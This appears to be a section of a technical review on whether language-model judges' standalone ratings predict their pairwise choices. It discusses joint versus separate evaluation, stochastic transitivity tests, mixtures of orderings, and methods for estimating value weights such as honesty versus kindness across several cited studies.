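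PRePair needs two extra calls for a single pair, although researchers can reuse each explanation when the same response appears in other pairs. The explanations also change which responses are chosen, so PRePair is a poor way to measure a model's ordinary choices.

### When a comparison is more accurate

Comparing responses also reveals differences that ratings miss. When Jeong and colleagues used responses not designed to mislead, choices matched the preferred response more often than ratings did. On 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench, GPT-4o's choices were 69% accurate and its ratings 52%. Tied ratings may explain part of this gap, because the researchers used the judge's written whole-number scores.

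A second test used expected scores, which avoided most ties. It had 358 pairs from the chat part of RewardBench, each with a preferred response.

| Judge | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Choices were still 4 to 12 points more accurate, so the advantage doesn't come only from breaking ties. The best-of-n study also suggests this, since its judge's choices revealed many differences between responses with equal ratings.

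These results seem at first to conflict with Hsee's. Comparing dictionaries led people to look past a torn cover and consider the number of entries, but comparing responses led judges to overlook a broken instruction and favour a confident tone. This may be because comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the options. People can't easily evaluate a dictionary's number of entries without seeing a second dictionary. But a judge can check whether a response has three paragraphs without seeing another response, so comparison adds little useful information and may make the difference in tone more noticeable.

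Separate judgements can also produce clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that when dinner sets were judged separately, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets together, they valued the larger set more. This joint judgement is the sensible one, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller set.

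Ratings are therefore better when the judge can check a response against a clear standard, such as a list of instructions, and when a writer might use style to hide a failure. They also record ties better. Choices are better when quality is a matter of degree and neither response is written to mislead, as with two competent drafts of an email. PRePair is a reasonable compromise when a judge has to compare responses that might be misleading, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. On MT-Bench, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's choices from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%.

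All of this concerns the accuracy of a model's judgements rather than whether its ratings predict its choices. If a judge favours assertive responses only when it compares them, its ratings of single responses won't reflect that bias and will mispredict its choices. A developer may still prefer the ratings for finding out which response is better, but predicting which one the model will pick requires a measure that includes the bias.

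### Ratings of money, alone and together

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg (October 2026), compares standalone ratings, joint ratings and choices from the same models. The models rated monetary outcomes, not written responses.

The researchers tested nine chat models and one base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. On a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), the models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They also chose between sure amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes. A second experiment replaced the amounts with percentage changes in a share price. In the main experiments, the researchers ran each model 30 times per condition and treated each run as a participant.

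Only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 gave ratings in all three formats: alone, one at a time with earlier answers in the prompt, and jointly, with all 40 outcomes in one prompt. The other eight models rated every outcome alone.

To describe how ratings grow with the amount, the researchers fitted this formula separately to gains and losses:

size of rating = scale × amount^exponent

An exponent of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating, while an exponent near 0 means that the rating barely depends on the amount. In the gambling experiment, the exponents for standalone ratings were between 0.01 and 0.37 for all nine chat models. For the two main models, the exponents rose towards 1 as the models were shown more of the other outcomes. Each cell below gives the exponent for gains, then for losses.

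| Model and experiment | Alone | Earlier answers in view | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambling | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano, gambling | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano, shares | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

For Kimi K2.5, the fitted standalone ratings are about 18 for winning £1 and 29 for winning £10. The joint ratings are about 5 and 42. A larger prize gets a higher rating in both formats, so either set of ratings would put two sure prizes in the right order.

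However, the formats can disagree about gambles, such as a choice between a 50% chance of winning £10 and a sure £4. If the gamble is valued at half the rating of £10, it scores 15 points in the standalone format, below the 24 for the sure £4. In the joint format, it scores 21, above the 17 for the sure £4. The gamble is worth £5 on average, and when Kimi K2.5 made its choices in separate prompts, it nearly always took the gamble if its average value was higher than the sure amount.

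Most models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they saw each outcome alone. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50, but losses of the same size at about −26. Eight of the nine chat models showed this pattern throughout the range, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, showed it only above about £2. The base model showed it too, but its ratings came from an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts.

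Joint ratings mostly removed this difference. It disappeared for GPT-5-nano in both experiments and for Kimi K2.5 in the share experiment. In the gambling experiment, Kimi K2.5's joint ratings reversed it, giving losses slightly more weight.

The choices didn't show the strong preference for gains either. The researchers estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to a loss compared with an equal gain. The estimates for the nine chat models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means equal weight. Typical human estimates are about 2, so the models' choices showed little of people's aversion to losses.

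In the three-condition test, the large change comes between standalone and joint ratings, and the choices resemble the joint ratings. This suggests that standalone ratings differ from choices because the model makes them without seeing the alternatives. Marks and Vollberg therefore caution against concluding that the models use one set of values for feelings and another for decisions.

For eight of the nine chat models, choice models based on standalone ratings fitted the choices worse than those based only on the amounts of money. For Kimi K2.5 in the gambling experiment, the ratings-based model matched 78% of choices and the best money-based one matched 93%. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices were too erratic for any money-based model to fit well.

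In the gambling experiment, joint ratings predicted GPT-5-nano's choices about as well as the amounts of money did (90% and 88%). This isn't surprising, because the ratings were nearly linear in the amounts and so contained almost the same information.

Kimi K2.5 was the other exception when its earlier answers were in the prompt. In the gambling experiment, its ratings matched 86% of choices, compared with 76% for the best money-based model. But fitting a money-based model separately to each participant gave a better Bayesian information criterion (819) than the ratings did (985), while a money-based model shared by all participants was worse (1,393). This criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. In the share experiment, the ratings' advantage over the shared model was small enough to be chance, and the separate fits were slightly better than the ratings. The exception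 may therefore have arisen because participants valued money differently, rather than because the ratings affected their choices.

The main caveat about the joint ratings is that the models returned 40 numbers in one list, which may lead them to spread their answers across the scale. The condition that shows the model its earlier answers is a better test, because the model still gives one rating per prompt. The exponents also rose in that condition, but only about halfway to 1, so the list format may account for some of the further rise in the joint ratings. Both conditions also use longer prompts than the standalone condition.

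In 25 of its 30 runs of the gambling experiment, GPT-5-nano produced its joint ratings by rounding the amount of money, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. The researchers accept these as legitimate ratings, but the model may have switched to copying numbers instead of judging each outcome more carefully. A written response has no such number to copy, so joint ratings of text may not move closer to choices in the same way.

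## Testing whether one set of scores can reproduce the choices

Better ratings can't always fix a mismatch with choices. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no ratings can predict all three choices. Predicting the first two means rating A above B and B above C, which puts A above C and contradicts the third choice. This limit applies to standalone ratings, joint ratings and any other method that gives each response a single number.

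### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Choices can form a cycle even if each follows a consistent ordering. For example, before each choice, a model might draw one of three equally likely orderings at random and pick the response ranked higher in it.

| Ordering drawn | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | A | B | A |
| B-C-A | B | B | C |
| C-A-B | A | C | C |
| **Most common choice** | **A (2/3)** | **B (2/3)** | **C (2/3)** |

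The most common choices form a cycle, so any set of scores can predict at most two of the three directions correctly. The best scores correctly predict 67% of choices on two pairs and 33% on the third. Their average is 56%, which is 11 points below the noise ceiling of 67% for single choices, and better ratings cannot close that gap.

The protocol for 200 pairs can't reveal cycles, because each response appears in only one pair. Detecting cycles requires at least three responses to each prompt and a comparison of every pair of them. With three responses each, 66 prompts give 198 pairs, which is almost the same number of comparisons.

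### Weak and strong transitivity

Because a model's choices vary, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices.

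The random utility model with independent, identical noise for each response implies the strong version. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. It is therefore at least as large as either, and a response with a larger lead is chosen at least as often.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
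|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No |

In the middle row, scores that rank A above B above C predict the most common choice in every pair, but they can't reproduce how often each response wins. A pattern of choices that violates strong transitivity therefore doesn't limit directional agreement unless it also violates weak transitivity.

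### Separating cycles from noise

Some cycles can arise by chance even when a model has one fixed score per response. Suppose a model follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the probabilities in the first row of the table above. If it makes each choice once, the probability of a cycle is (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.16) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.84), or about 15%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models judge long answers to the same question and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A model with fixed scores could therefore produce as many cycles as Gemini-2.5 did.

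Simulations show how many cycles to expect. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, collected 20,000 forced choices between films from each of eight models. They compared the share of triples that form a cycle with the shares in two simulations that use the same pairs and the same number of comparisons. One simulation chooses by coin toss, which gives cycles in 25% of triples if each pair meets once. The other draws choices from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the model's own choices. If the model's choices contain more cycles than the Bradley-Terry simulation, that is evidence that a single set of scores can't reproduce them.

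Finding no excess doesn't show that the choices are transitive, because the study may simply have too few comparisons. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test. It assumes that weak transitivity fails and rejects that assumption only if the data are far enough from any cycle. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with the same frequency *p*, above one half, the test statistic for *n* comparisons per pair is:

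2n × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The threshold at the 5% level is 4.23. With *p* at 70%, the statistic is 16.5 for 100 comparisons per pair and 1.6 for ten, and it passes the threshold at about 26 comparisons. With ten comparisons per pair, the model would have to make the same choice nine times in each pair to pass. The nine-out-of-ten figure is approximate, since Toyoda checked the test with 100 comparisons or more. With more than three responses, the triple closest to a cycle determines the result, so three responses of nearly equal quality can make the result for the whole set inconclusive.

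Tests can also use the size of each preference. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests of this kind that detect cyclical preferences much more reliably than the classical Kendall–Smith test when the number of items is fixed.

### Seven models and four tasks

The broadest test of a single ordering comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young (2026). They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and decided which of two people a runaway car should kill, using cases from the Moral Machine experiment.

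Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task repeatedly. The researchers used four versions of the prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. They then tested for a single noisy ordering as follows:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability that one beats the other. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as the gap grows.
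3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve, with the same number of comparisons as the real data.
4. Measure how far the real and simulated choices fall short of strong transitivity, averaged over triples of items.

In nearly all combinations of model and task, one set of scores reproduced the real choices less well than the simulated ones. In one group of three people, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

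Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and presentation order. The excess shortfall remained in all 27 model-task pairs listed in their appendix, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. The median excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities but 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral task. Six of the seven models had their largest listed excess on the moral task.

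These results don't show how much accuracy a single set of scores would lose, because they mostly concern strong transitivity, which choices can violate without forming a cycle. The paper also gives conflicting violation rates. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities, the main text reports an average of 5.7% of triples and an appendix reports 42%. The fitted curve is an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the smallest excesses are weak evidence.

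### Mixtures of orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each choice, the model draws one ordering according to fixed weights and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to that ordering's scores, but it sometimes picks at random instead.

The table gives the *effective number* of orderings, which accounts for their weights. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. A dagger marks a fit that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

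| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In nine of the 28 model-task pairs, a single ordering fit the choices as well as a mixture of orderings, or nearly as well. Three of these pairs came from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 4 31B, two from Qwen 3.6 35B and one from OLMo 3 7B. All nine still had more violations of strong transitivity than the simulations did. OLMo 3 7B's excess on half-lives was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study, so neither one ordering nor a mixture fully explains those choices.

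To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most on half-lives and the moral task, and little or not at all on cities and jokes.

A better fit from a mixture of orderings doesn't show that a model has several sets of values. For example, on a factual task about city size, two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver as the third-largest city on the list, while the most common ordering ranks it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver, which is how Chawla and colleagues interpret it. They say that choices behave as if they came from several orderings and make no claim about the mechanism. They also note that their statistical model can't distinguish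 a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

A single fixed rule can produce cycles too. Suppose a judge compares replies on honesty, kindness and brevity, and picks the one that wins on more of these criteria. If honesty ranks the replies A-B-C, kindness ranks them B-C-A and brevity ranks them C-A-B, the judge always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. These three win rates add up to 300%. No mixture of orderings can reproduce them, because each ordering matches at most two of the three choices, which limits the total to 200%. But if noise lowered each rate to 65%, the total would be 195%, and a mixture could reproduce the rates exactly.

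### A transitivity test on moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on choices between moral violations. The model had to choose the morally worse of two violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers. The two violations in each pair were of different principles, drawn from a set of seven: authority, physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity.

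The researchers sorted existing scenarios into six blocks by severity, with one scenario per principle in each block. They gave each block's 21 pairs to five models in both presentation orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. They turned reasoning off so that they could read the probabilities each model assigned to answering "1" or "2" instead of repeating each prompt.

| Standard | Sets that met it |
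|---|---|
| One ordering matches every pair at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ordering matches every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of orderings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard. Chance would produce far fewer than the 36 sets that met the weakest standard, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of pairwise winners among seven items are transitive.

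The orderings were unstable, however. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. In one block, physical care fell from first to second to last in Grok's ranking. Position bias can even create a transitive ordering. If every pair presents its principles in the order of the same list, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the principles in that order.

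Averaging each model's 12 sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then met both the 50% standard and the mixture standard, with similar rankings that put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| Set of choices | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Ordering |
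|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | X-Y-Z |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | Y-Z-X |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

Wasson and colleagues found more support for a single ordering than for a mixture, while Chawla and colleagues found the opposite. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different standards. A set of choices that matches one ordering in every pair passes the 50% standard, but it can still violate strong transitivity and so fail the test for a single noisy ordering, as in the 90%, 60% and 70% example.

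The standards for mixtures differ even more. Chawla, Thompson and Young showed that a mixture often predicts better than one ordering, whereas the moral-principles test required an exact match. If a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z 99.9% of the time each, any mixture that matches those rates must put X over Z at least 99.8% of the time, so a model that chooses X over Z only 99% of the time fails. The moral-principles paper leaves a blank where it should give the allowed error, so readers can't tell how many of the 47 failures were this small.

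Pooling the data may also explain part of the difference. The mixture fits combined several prompts and both presentation orders, and the moral-principles study shows that choices can look like a mixture when conditions are combined, even if they don't in each condition alone. Some of the fitted orderings could therefore reflect different prompts. Fitting the mixture separately to each prompt and presentation order would help check this.

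### Stated payments and exchange payments

Even if a model's choices are transitive, the sizes of its preferences may not fit one set of scores. If a model values A at $10 more than B, and B at $10 more than C, it should value A at $20 more than C. If the stated difference is $50 instead, the ordering is still A, B, C, but no single set of scores can produce all three differences.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the amounts that models give for flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question. For the first, they showed a single item without a price and asked for the most the person would pay. For the second, they showed two priced offers and asked how much to add to the second offer's price to make the person indifferent between them.

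If both answers reflect the same values, they should satisfy:

exchange payment = (value of second − its price) − (value of first − its price)

Suppose that, by the model's answers, the person would pay at most $500 for a flight that costs $400 and at most $450 for one that costs $300. The first offer leaves a surplus of $100 and the second $150, so the second could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent between them. If the model puts this difference at $90 when it is given both offers, no single set of values fits all its answers.

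The study asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. It divided each model's questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the person, then found the values that best fitted each group's average answers. It used simulation to check whether the remaining errors were larger than noise would produce. For five models, they were larger in all nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, they were larger in four.

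The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel figures aren't directly comparable, because each hotel group had only three values to fit 23 questions, while each flight group had 19 values to fit 38.

The test most relevant to ratings directly compares single-item answers with exchange answers. Depending on the model, the two differed by more than noise in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest number of clear reversals, with six. Single-item values can therefore misstate the size of a preference much more often than its direction.

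The answers also depended on how many steps the researchers divided a comparison into. The payment for exchanging one offer for another should equal the sum of the payments along a series of intermediate offers. When Ford and colleagues divided four such comparisons into 16 steps instead of two, GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8% to 36% of the price. All six models had larger errors with 16 steps, but four comparisons are too few to establish a general pattern.

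These questions differ from ratings and choices because the models estimated someone else's preferences, gave amounts of money instead of picking a winner, and saw only one wording of each type of question. The formula also assumes a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price.

### Transitive choices and the wrong ratings

Ratings can predict the direction of every choice only if the choices are transitive. If they are, some set of scores will predict them, but the model's standalone ratings may not be those scores. For example, if a model always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C predict every choice, while standalone ratings of 1, 2 and 3 would get every choice wrong. In a less extreme case, the amounts of money in gambles predicted Kimi K2.5's choices between them better than its standalone ratings did.

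A study can measure how much accuracy is lost to cycles and how much to the ratings by fitting scores to the choices themselves. It uses half of the repeated choices to find the ordering that best matches them, then measures that ordering's accuracy on the other half. Suppose the noise ceiling is 88%, the fitted ordering reaches 84% and the standalone ratings reach 70%. Cycles then account for about 4 points of lost accuracy and the ratings for 14, so better ratings could help a lot. If the fitted ordering reached only 72%, improving the ratings would help little, and a developer should collect choices instead.

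Scores that fit one set of choices may not fit another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different position could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than another could change the strength of the model's preference between the original two. The ordering of the options stayed relatively stable, and the shifts affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent.

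## Testing the prediction when values conflict

An overall rating reduces a response's qualities to one number. If one reply is more honest and another is kinder, a model can give both the same overall rating and still choose the more honest one nearly every time. To test whether ratings predict choices less well in such cases, a study needs pairs with a value conflict and comparable pairs without one.

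### Conflict pairs and control pairs

A *conflict pair* is a pair with a value conflict. In a *control pair*, one response does better on both values. A researcher can get both kinds from the same prompt by writing four replies. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a first novel with lively dialogue and slow pacing:

| | Kind | Unkind |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | The dialogue is lively, and a faster middle would help it shine. | The middle drags so badly that I nearly gave up. |
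| **Dishonest** | It's perfect. Send it to publishers today. | There isn't one good line in it. |

The honest, unkind reply and the dishonest, kind one form a conflict pair, while the honest, kind reply and the dishonest, unkind one form a control pair. The other four pairs differ on only one value, so they help estimate how much each value counts.

The researcher should decide which pairs are conflicts before seeing any of the model's choices. Otherwise they may label a pair a conflict because the model's choice was surprising, which guarantees that ratings will predict choices in conflicts badly.

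*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows how to construct conflict items, although its task involves communication rather than values. A speaker knows a hidden pair of objects and picks one description from a fixed menu to help a listener pick out the pair from 100 possibilities. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" fits best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the vocabulary. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair less well but is more informative, because it applies to only 231 objects. An item is a conflict if the best-fitting description differs from the most informative one. Huynh calculated fit and informativeness from human ratings of the objects, generated 200,000 candidate items, and selected 500 conflicts and 500 controls without using any model's answers.

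Huynh also calculated the results that random choices would give. The study tested seven models with three scoring methods, giving 21 combinations. The models' choices depended on the item in all 21. But on the 125 conflict items about size, the choices in eight combinations did not help the listener measurably more than random choices would. Likewise, a model that reliably picks the same reply in a conflict pair may be responding to the reply's length or tone instead of its honesty or kindness.

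The labels also need to match the judge's own view of each response. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used data in which people judged responses both overall and on separate criteria. They examined pairs where one response scored better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. People preferred the other response overall in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the criterion scores were their own. The figure was 28.8% when the scores were averages from other people.

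A study of a language model can satisfy both requirements. Before the model makes any choices, the researcher writes replies to fit the four cells, has the model rate each one alone for honesty and for kindness, and keeps the pairs whose ratings match the intended pattern. The analysis should use new ratings of those pairs, because selecting pairs on noisy ratings makes the gaps look larger than they are.

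### Matching on the rating gap

Control pairs usually have larger overall rating gaps than conflict pairs, because a response's lead on one value adds to its lead on the other in a control pair but is partly offset by its deficit in a conflict pair. Suppose the overall rating is the average of honesty and kindness. A response that leads by 4 points on both values leads by 4 overall, while one that leads by 4 on honesty and trails by 2 on kindness leads by only 1. With a logistic slope of 0.5 for both pairs, the higher-rated response wins 88% of the time in the control pair and 62% in the conflict pair. The ratings appear to predict choices less well in the conflict pair, by 26 percentage points, even though the relationship between rating gap and choice is the same in both.

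To avoid this, the researcher can match each conflict pair with a control pair that has the same gap in overall rating. The replies in the control pair may need to differ only slightly, for example by half a point on each value. Conflict pairs with equal overall ratings are difficult to match, because in a control pair the reply that is better on both values should get a higher overall rating. It makes sense to analyse these tied pairs separately and measure how often the model still has a stable choice.

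A regression can make the same comparison without exact matching:

log-odds of choosing the first response = slope × rating gap + change in slope × rating gap × conflict

Conflict is 1 for a conflict pair and 0 for a control pair. If the slope is 0.5 and the change is −0.3, a response rated two points higher than the other should win 73% of the time in control pairs but only 60% in conflict pairs. A change near zero would mean that ratings predict choices about equally well in both kinds of pair.

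The study should also calculate a noise ceiling for each set, since a model may be less consistent when values conflict. With 200 unrelated pairs of each kind and agreement near 75%, the difference between the two sets has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so a smaller study could easily miss a real drop in agreement.

### What equal overall ratings miss

Take a conflict pair in which both replies get the same overall rating, but the model picks A in 80% of repeats.

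| | Honesty | Kindness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Reply B | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The overall gap is 0, so the ratings predict an even split. A guess based on the overall ratings is right 50% of the time, 30 points below the noise ceiling of 80% for this pair.

The ratings for each value contain more information. If each value has a fixed weight, the random utility model gives:

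log-odds of choosing A = honesty weight × 4 − kindness weight × 5

A probability of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Many combinations of weights produce that number:

| Honesty weight | Kindness weight | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

Kindness doesn't matter to the model at all in the top row, but it matters a great deal in the bottom row. We can't tell which is true from one pair, however many times the model repeats the choice. We can conclude only that a point of honesty counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a point of kindness, because otherwise the model would choose B at least half the time.

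If the overall rating is also a weighted sum, equal overall ratings imply that honesty counts exactly 1.25 times as much as kindness. The model therefore gave honesty relatively more weight when it chose than when it rated. Rounding in the overall ratings could explain part of the difference.

Pan and colleagues used a similar argument to show that a list of criteria often doesn't determine a winner. One of their examples has two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and is very short. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the weights favour detail, and the second wins by the same margin if they favour a brief recommendation.

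The researchers then gave judges a table showing which response was better on each of five criteria, and told them not to pick a winner if each response was better on at least one. Six open models with reasoning turned off followed the rule on all 2,855 control pairs, but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, 577 of these choices stayed with the same response. All 577 favoured the response that won on more criteria, although the prompt had explicitly banned choosing that way. When the two responses won on the same number of criteria, no choice stayed the same after the swap. In a separate test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only two of 9,720 conflicts.

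When forced to choose in a conflict pair, a model may therefore just count the criteria that favor each response. This is a reason to use pairs with one value on each side, where the count is tied.

### Estimating value weights from many pairs

A second pair with a different balance of rating gaps lets us solve for the weights. Suppose reply C scores 2 points higher than D on honesty and 5 points lower on kindness, and the model picks C 40% of the time (log-odds of −0.41).

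- First pair: 4 × honesty weight − 5 × kindness weight = 1.39
- Second pair: 2 × honesty weight − 5 × kindness weight = −0.41

Subtracting one equation from the other gives an honesty weight of 0.90, and the kindness weight is then 0.44, so a point of honesty counts about twice as much as a point of kindness. A second pair with gaps of 2 and −2.5 wouldn't have helped, because its equation would be the first one divided by two.

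Real choices are noisy, so a study would fit the weights to many pairs with a logistic regression. Conflict pairs alone may not be enough, because a large lead on honesty often comes with a large deficit on kindness, and the two effects are then hard to separate. Adding control pairs and pairs that differ on only one value helps. The study should then test the weights on new pairs. If the separate ratings for honesty and kindness predict new choices better than the overall rating does, the model's ratings of single responses contained the information needed to predict its choices, but the overall rating lost it.

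How often a value wins is a poor measure of its weight. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They dropped the least consistent models and counted only the dilemmas in which a model picked the same action in four versions of the prompt. The models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of these cases, long-term over short-term benefits in 84%, community over the individual in 72%, and mercy over justice in 68%. The models may give truth a large weight, or the dilemmas may have involved serious lies and minor loyalties. Separating these explanations requires a measure of how much is at stake on each side.

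Actions often serve several values at once. In one dilemma from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025), disclosing a health condition supports honesty, courage and compassion, among others, while keeping quiet supports privacy and independence. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, a system that estimates the skill of individual players from the results of team games. Each value is a player and each action is a team, so a value gets a high score if actions that include it keep winning when the other values on its team change. Giving every value on the winning side equal credit would exaggerate the importance of values that merely appear alongside a strong one.

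Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated weights for honesty and kindness using a model of polite speech from psychology. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on something they made, such as a cake. The language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it, then picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". Leaving out a third term, for how the speaker wants to come across, the value of a phrase is:

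value of phrase = information weight × log(probability that the listener infers the true rating) + social weight × rating the listener expects

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" assigns one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the probability is 0.25 and the average is 2.4 stars. With an information weight of 0.6 and a social weight of 0.4, "terrible" scores 0.35 and "not amazing" scores 0.13. If the weights are swapped, "terrible" scores 0.63 and "not amazing" scores 0.89. Using eight phrases and ratings from one to five stars provides many different trade-offs, which makes it possible to estimate the weights.

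The method also connects separate judgements to choices, because the researchers estimated each phrase's meaning by asking the model yes-or-no questions about one phrase at a time. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information and less on kindness. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instructions shifted people's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the method is more useful now than these weights.

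Any estimate of weights can go wrong if it leaves out something that affects choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI responses, but the survey of their priorities hadn't asked about it. Weights estimated from the first turn of a conversation correctly predicted which of two later responses a person preferred in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. A study of honesty and kindness should include length in the regression.

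Separate ratings for each criterion may also be too crude. *CriterAlign* (2026) reports attempts to predict which of two pieces of code people preferred. Scoring each response alone on each criterion and adding the scores was 47.5% accurate, and weights chosen by a language model raised this only to 49.6%. With a different rubric method, comparing the responses directly on each criterion raised accuracy from at most 55.0% to 61.8%. These figures measure agreement with people rather than with the model's own choices, but they suggest that better weights can't fully make up for poor ratings of single responses.

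### Direct evidence on value conflicts

A direct test has a model rate complete responses one at a time and then choose between the same responses. Very few direct tests involve value conflicts. The closest is an experiment by Chetvergov and colleagues, which included GLM-4.7. The responses to personal situations expressed different values, but the experiment had no matched control pairs and used different wording for the rating and choice questions.

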